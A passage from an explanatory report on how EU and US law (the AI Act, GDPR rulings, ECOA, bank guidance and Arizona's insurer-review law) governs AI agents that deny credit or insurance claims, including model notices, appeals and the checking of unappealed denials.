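Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If an organisation starts using a high-risk system before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only if the system's design changes significantly after that date, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. As worded, the exemption covers almost the whole Act, which would include Article 86. It isn't clear how the exemption applies to an agent when the supplier replaces the model but the lender's own text stays the same. The labels may change a great deal, and a lender that kept no record of model versions could not show when the model changed.

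Annex III also leaves out some high-stakes decisions. It covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, but a private insurer that uses an agent to refuse individual claims may fall outside it. The bank in the Tarn Valley case may also fall outside it, because the bank is screening a company for hidden owners, not assessing a person's credit.

### What "effective oversight" means for an agent

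Article 14 requires a design that helps overseers understand what the system can and can't do, avoid relying on it too much, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 also requires overseers to have competence, training and authority.

Dr Lund had the authority to reverse the agent's label, but she could not easily see that it had never requested the earlier records. To oversee an agent, a reviewer needs a list of its searches, a way to run another, and a guarantee that an adverse label won't take effect before the review is finished. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An insurer that plants wrong labels in its reviewers' queue and records how many they catch would at least have evidence of whether the oversight works.

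The logging duty is vague as well. Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, but not for systems that assess credit or job applications. A careless reader might think a log that held only the time and the label would comply. Six months is a short time to keep logs, since a borrower may discover only a year later that a refusal was wrong. Some laws on lending or insurance require longer retention. An operator should keep the record at least until the last date for an appeal or a lawsuit.

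Nannini and colleagues found in April 2026 that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises parts of the Act, had published no guidance specifically about agents. The standard on logging and human oversight was still a working draft. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This seems right, and it makes keeping an anchor set and a record of configurations a matter of legal compliance as well as good practice. The Omnibus adds little guidance. Its list of codes for the bodies that test AI systems mentions "Agentic AI" as an example of an emerging technology, but doesn't define the term.

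Adding a human signature doesn't necessarily take a system out of the high-risk class. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, in its draft guidance on employment systems, the Commission looks at how much a system actually influences a decision.

An applicant may also get help from a public body. Under the Omnibus, authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce discrimination law, can get documents about an AI system through the national market surveillance authority. That authority can demand the documents from the organisation using the system. If one company supplies both the model and the system, the AI Office usually supervises the system directly and can order the company to preserve data and documents. Systems provided by many financial institutions are an exception.

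### Data protection and two court rulings

European data protection law already gives people some of the rights that the AI Act has delayed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in a separate bill in November 2025, so the text may have changed since.

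Under EU law, producing a score can count as a "solely" automated decision even when someone else decides what to do with it. A German woman whose loan application had failed asked the credit bureau SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and said that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved two companies, so an insurer could argue that the ruling doesn't cover its own employee checking an agent's labels. But the court's reasoning would probably apply if that employee has agreed with the last thousand labels.

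In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A lender can find this out by changing one fact and running the case again. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the material to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

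In an opinion piece written before the AI Act was adopted, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, asked what the Act's right to an explanation would add if the GDPR already contained one. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, it probably adds most for decisions in which a person plays a real part. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover those decisions, but Article 86 of the AI Act covers any decision taken "on the basis of the output" of a listed system (*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). In its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC insists that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. Article 86 requires only that they be "clear and meaningful". These rights all belong to individuals, so Tarn Valley Imports has none, although J. Marsh and R. Pell have rights over their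 own data.

### US rules for credit, banks and insurers

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, or explain how to request them, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The regulation rules out vague reasons such as "internal standards" or a failure to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

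That requirement is hard for an agent to meet. Of the 200 hypothetical denials, all of which cited low income, 30 reversed when the lender changed only the postcode but not when it raised the income. A notice to those 30 people that mentions only income would be specific and easy to understand, but it would leave out a factor that affected the result.

Bank regulators have so far let banks choose their own controls for AI agents. The Federal Reserve issued its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with two other agencies in April 2026. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance and states that a bank's own risk management should guide its choice of controls for such tools. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that the general expectations for bank risk management still apply to these tools.

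The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. If a bank uses a trained classifier to filter customers, an agent to read the remaining files and a few lines of code to multiply the ownership stakes, the guidance covers only the classifier. A bank could follow it exactly, validating the classifier thoroughly, and never test the agent or the code. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, so a bank is unlikely to be punished for doing more or less than it suggests, though the agencies can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies plan to ask banks for information about generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

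Arizona has a firmer rule for health insurers. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since mid-2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review every denial of a claim or prior authorisation that is based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The Arizona Medical Association, which proposed the law, says in *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) that it stops insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker.

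The law never mentions AI. According to the Arizona Legislature's text, an earlier version passed by the House would have banned insurers from using AI to deny claims on medical grounds, but the final law dropped the ban. The enacted wording is broader because it also covers recommendations from a nurse or an outside company, but weaker because it lets a director follow the agent's recommendation as long as it isn't the only basis for the decision. House Bill 2175 doesn't specify how anyone would prove that there was another basis. In Ms Ortega's case, the best evidence is the sentence Dr Lund deleted. The evidence would be much stronger if Dr Lund had written down her own view before she saw the agent's label.

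State insurance regulators are also testing a common way to examine insurers' AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, their joint organisation, has written a set of questions called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, and twelve states joined a pilot in 2026. Examiners ask how many AI systems an insurer uses, how it governs them, which ones are high-risk and what data they use. Good answers would show that an insurer has procedures, but an examiner would have to read some individual records to find a mistake like the one in Ms Ortega's claim.

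### A poor notice and a good one

Arizona already required the medical director to sign a written denial with an explanation, according to a bill summary from the Arizona Legislature (2025). Another, from the Arizona House of Representatives, says that a written determination has to include its basis, the criteria used, the clinical reasons and the rationale. An insurer could still send Ms Ortega something like this:

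> Your claim has been denied because the service was not medically necessary under our clinical guidelines. Our advanced review process considered all relevant information. You may appeal in accordance with your plan documents.

She can't tell from this letter which guideline the insurer used or what it thought was missing. She may suppose that a doctor has decided her back pain isn't serious, and give up. A better notice might read:

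> We have not paid for the MRI scan of your lower back on 20 August 2026 ($1,150). We pay for this scan if you had at least six weeks of physiotherapy in the six months before it (criterion 4.2, copy enclosed). We found two visits, on 6 and 13 July, but we looked only at claims sent to us since you joined on 1 July. Dr Shah wrote that you had physiotherapy but gave no dates. If you had treatment before July, please send us a bill or a note from your physiotherapist with the dates. If it shows six weeks or more between 20 February and 20 August, we will pay the claim. An AI system searched our records and recommended this decision. Dr P. Lund, our medical director, reviewed the file and made the decision. You can appeal free of charge, by phone or with the enclosed form, which gives the deadline. A doctor who had no part in this decision will look at your claim from the beginning. You can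 ask for the full record, including every search the AI system made. If you still disagree, you can ask for a review by someone outside the company.

The sentence about where the insurer looked is the most useful because it lets Ms Ortega see at once what is missing. It also takes almost no effort to write, since the software can fill it in from the recorded search. Before promising to pay, the insurer should check that six weeks of treatment would have met the criterion and that no other ground for refusal remains.

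Some organisations can't be this open. In many countries, for example, a bank that has reported a customer for suspected money laundering isn't allowed to reveal the report. It can still keep the complete record and let an independent reviewer read it. A lender worried that precise notices will help people forge evidence would do better to check the documents, for instance by calling the physiotherapist, than to give every honest applicant a vague notice.

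### A fresh decision, and the people who didn't appeal

Arizona insurers must offer an expedited review for urgent cases, an initial appeal and an independent external review, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. The initial appeal is useful only if the person who hears it can reach a different decision. Running the agent again wouldn't count as an appeal, because the agent would probably search the same claims and find the same two visits.

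The insurer gives Ms Ortega's appeal to a second doctor but at first hides the agent's label and Dr Lund's decision. The second doctor reads the claim, the letter and the physiotherapist's note Ms Ortega sent, finds seven weeks of treatment and approves the claim. She opens the full record only after that, to find out what went wrong. She needs the authority to pay without asking Dr Lund, and the insurer shouldn't count reversals against either doctor.

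Many organisations would stop there, although the agent has probably made the same mistake before. The insurer can search its saved records for every denial under criterion 4.2 where the patient had been a member for less than six months and the agent hadn't requested earlier records. Suppose it finds 140, and only 11 of those patients appealed. The insurer should request the missing records for the other 129. If they show that 80 of those patients had enough treatment, it owes them payment even though they didn't appeal.

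The agent also needs correcting. Ordinary code can compare the joining date with the period in the criterion and require a request to the previous insurer whenever the membership is too short. This change must pass the admission test like any other, and some of the 140 files should go into the reference set with their corrected labels.

### The cost of appeals

The obvious objection to these measures is that they cost too much. An insurer buys an agent to save staff time, but detailed notices will encourage more people to appeal, and each appeal takes a doctor perhaps an hour. Some of those appeals will be over claims the insurer was right to refuse.

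If the agent saves ten minutes on each of 10,000 claims a month, it saves about 1,670 hours. If the insurer denies 1,000 claims and patients appeal 120 of them, reviewing the appeals at an hour each takes 120 hours. Even if clearer notices tripled the number of appeals, the reviews would take 360 hours and the insurer would keep most of the time saved. A doctor's hour costs more than a clerk's, so an organisation should do this calculation with its own wages. The insurer can also avoid many appeals by asking a question before it denies a claim. A short message asking Dr Shah for the physiotherapy dates would have prevented both Ms Ortega's denial and her appeal.

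Evidence from US health insurance suggests that insurers reverse many refusals when someone appeals. KFF, a health-policy research group, counted 3.2 million prior-authorisation requests that private Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly denied in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7 per cent of these denials, but the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the appealed denials. The figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved, and some reversals happened because a doctor sent a missing document.

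People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the 81.7 per cent reversal rate on appeal isn't an error rate for all denials. Multiplying that rate by the share of denials that were appealed shows that the plans reversed about 10 per cent of all denials. About 88 per cent of denials were never appealed, and the figures don't measure how many of those were wrong. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that an agent is working well, especially if its notices are hard to understand.

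An insurer can estimate how many unappealed denials were wrong by having doctors review a random sample of them. Suppose they review 200 of the 880 in a month and find that 30, or 15 per cent, were wrong. The total number of wrong denials among the 880 is then probably about 130, with a plausible range from 90 to 175. At an hour per file, the review takes 200 hours, which is more than the appeals take, so the insurer might do it twice a year. When money is short, the insurer could save doctors' time by having a clerk handle appeals that only add a missing document, since a clerk can check the document against the criterion and approve the appeal.
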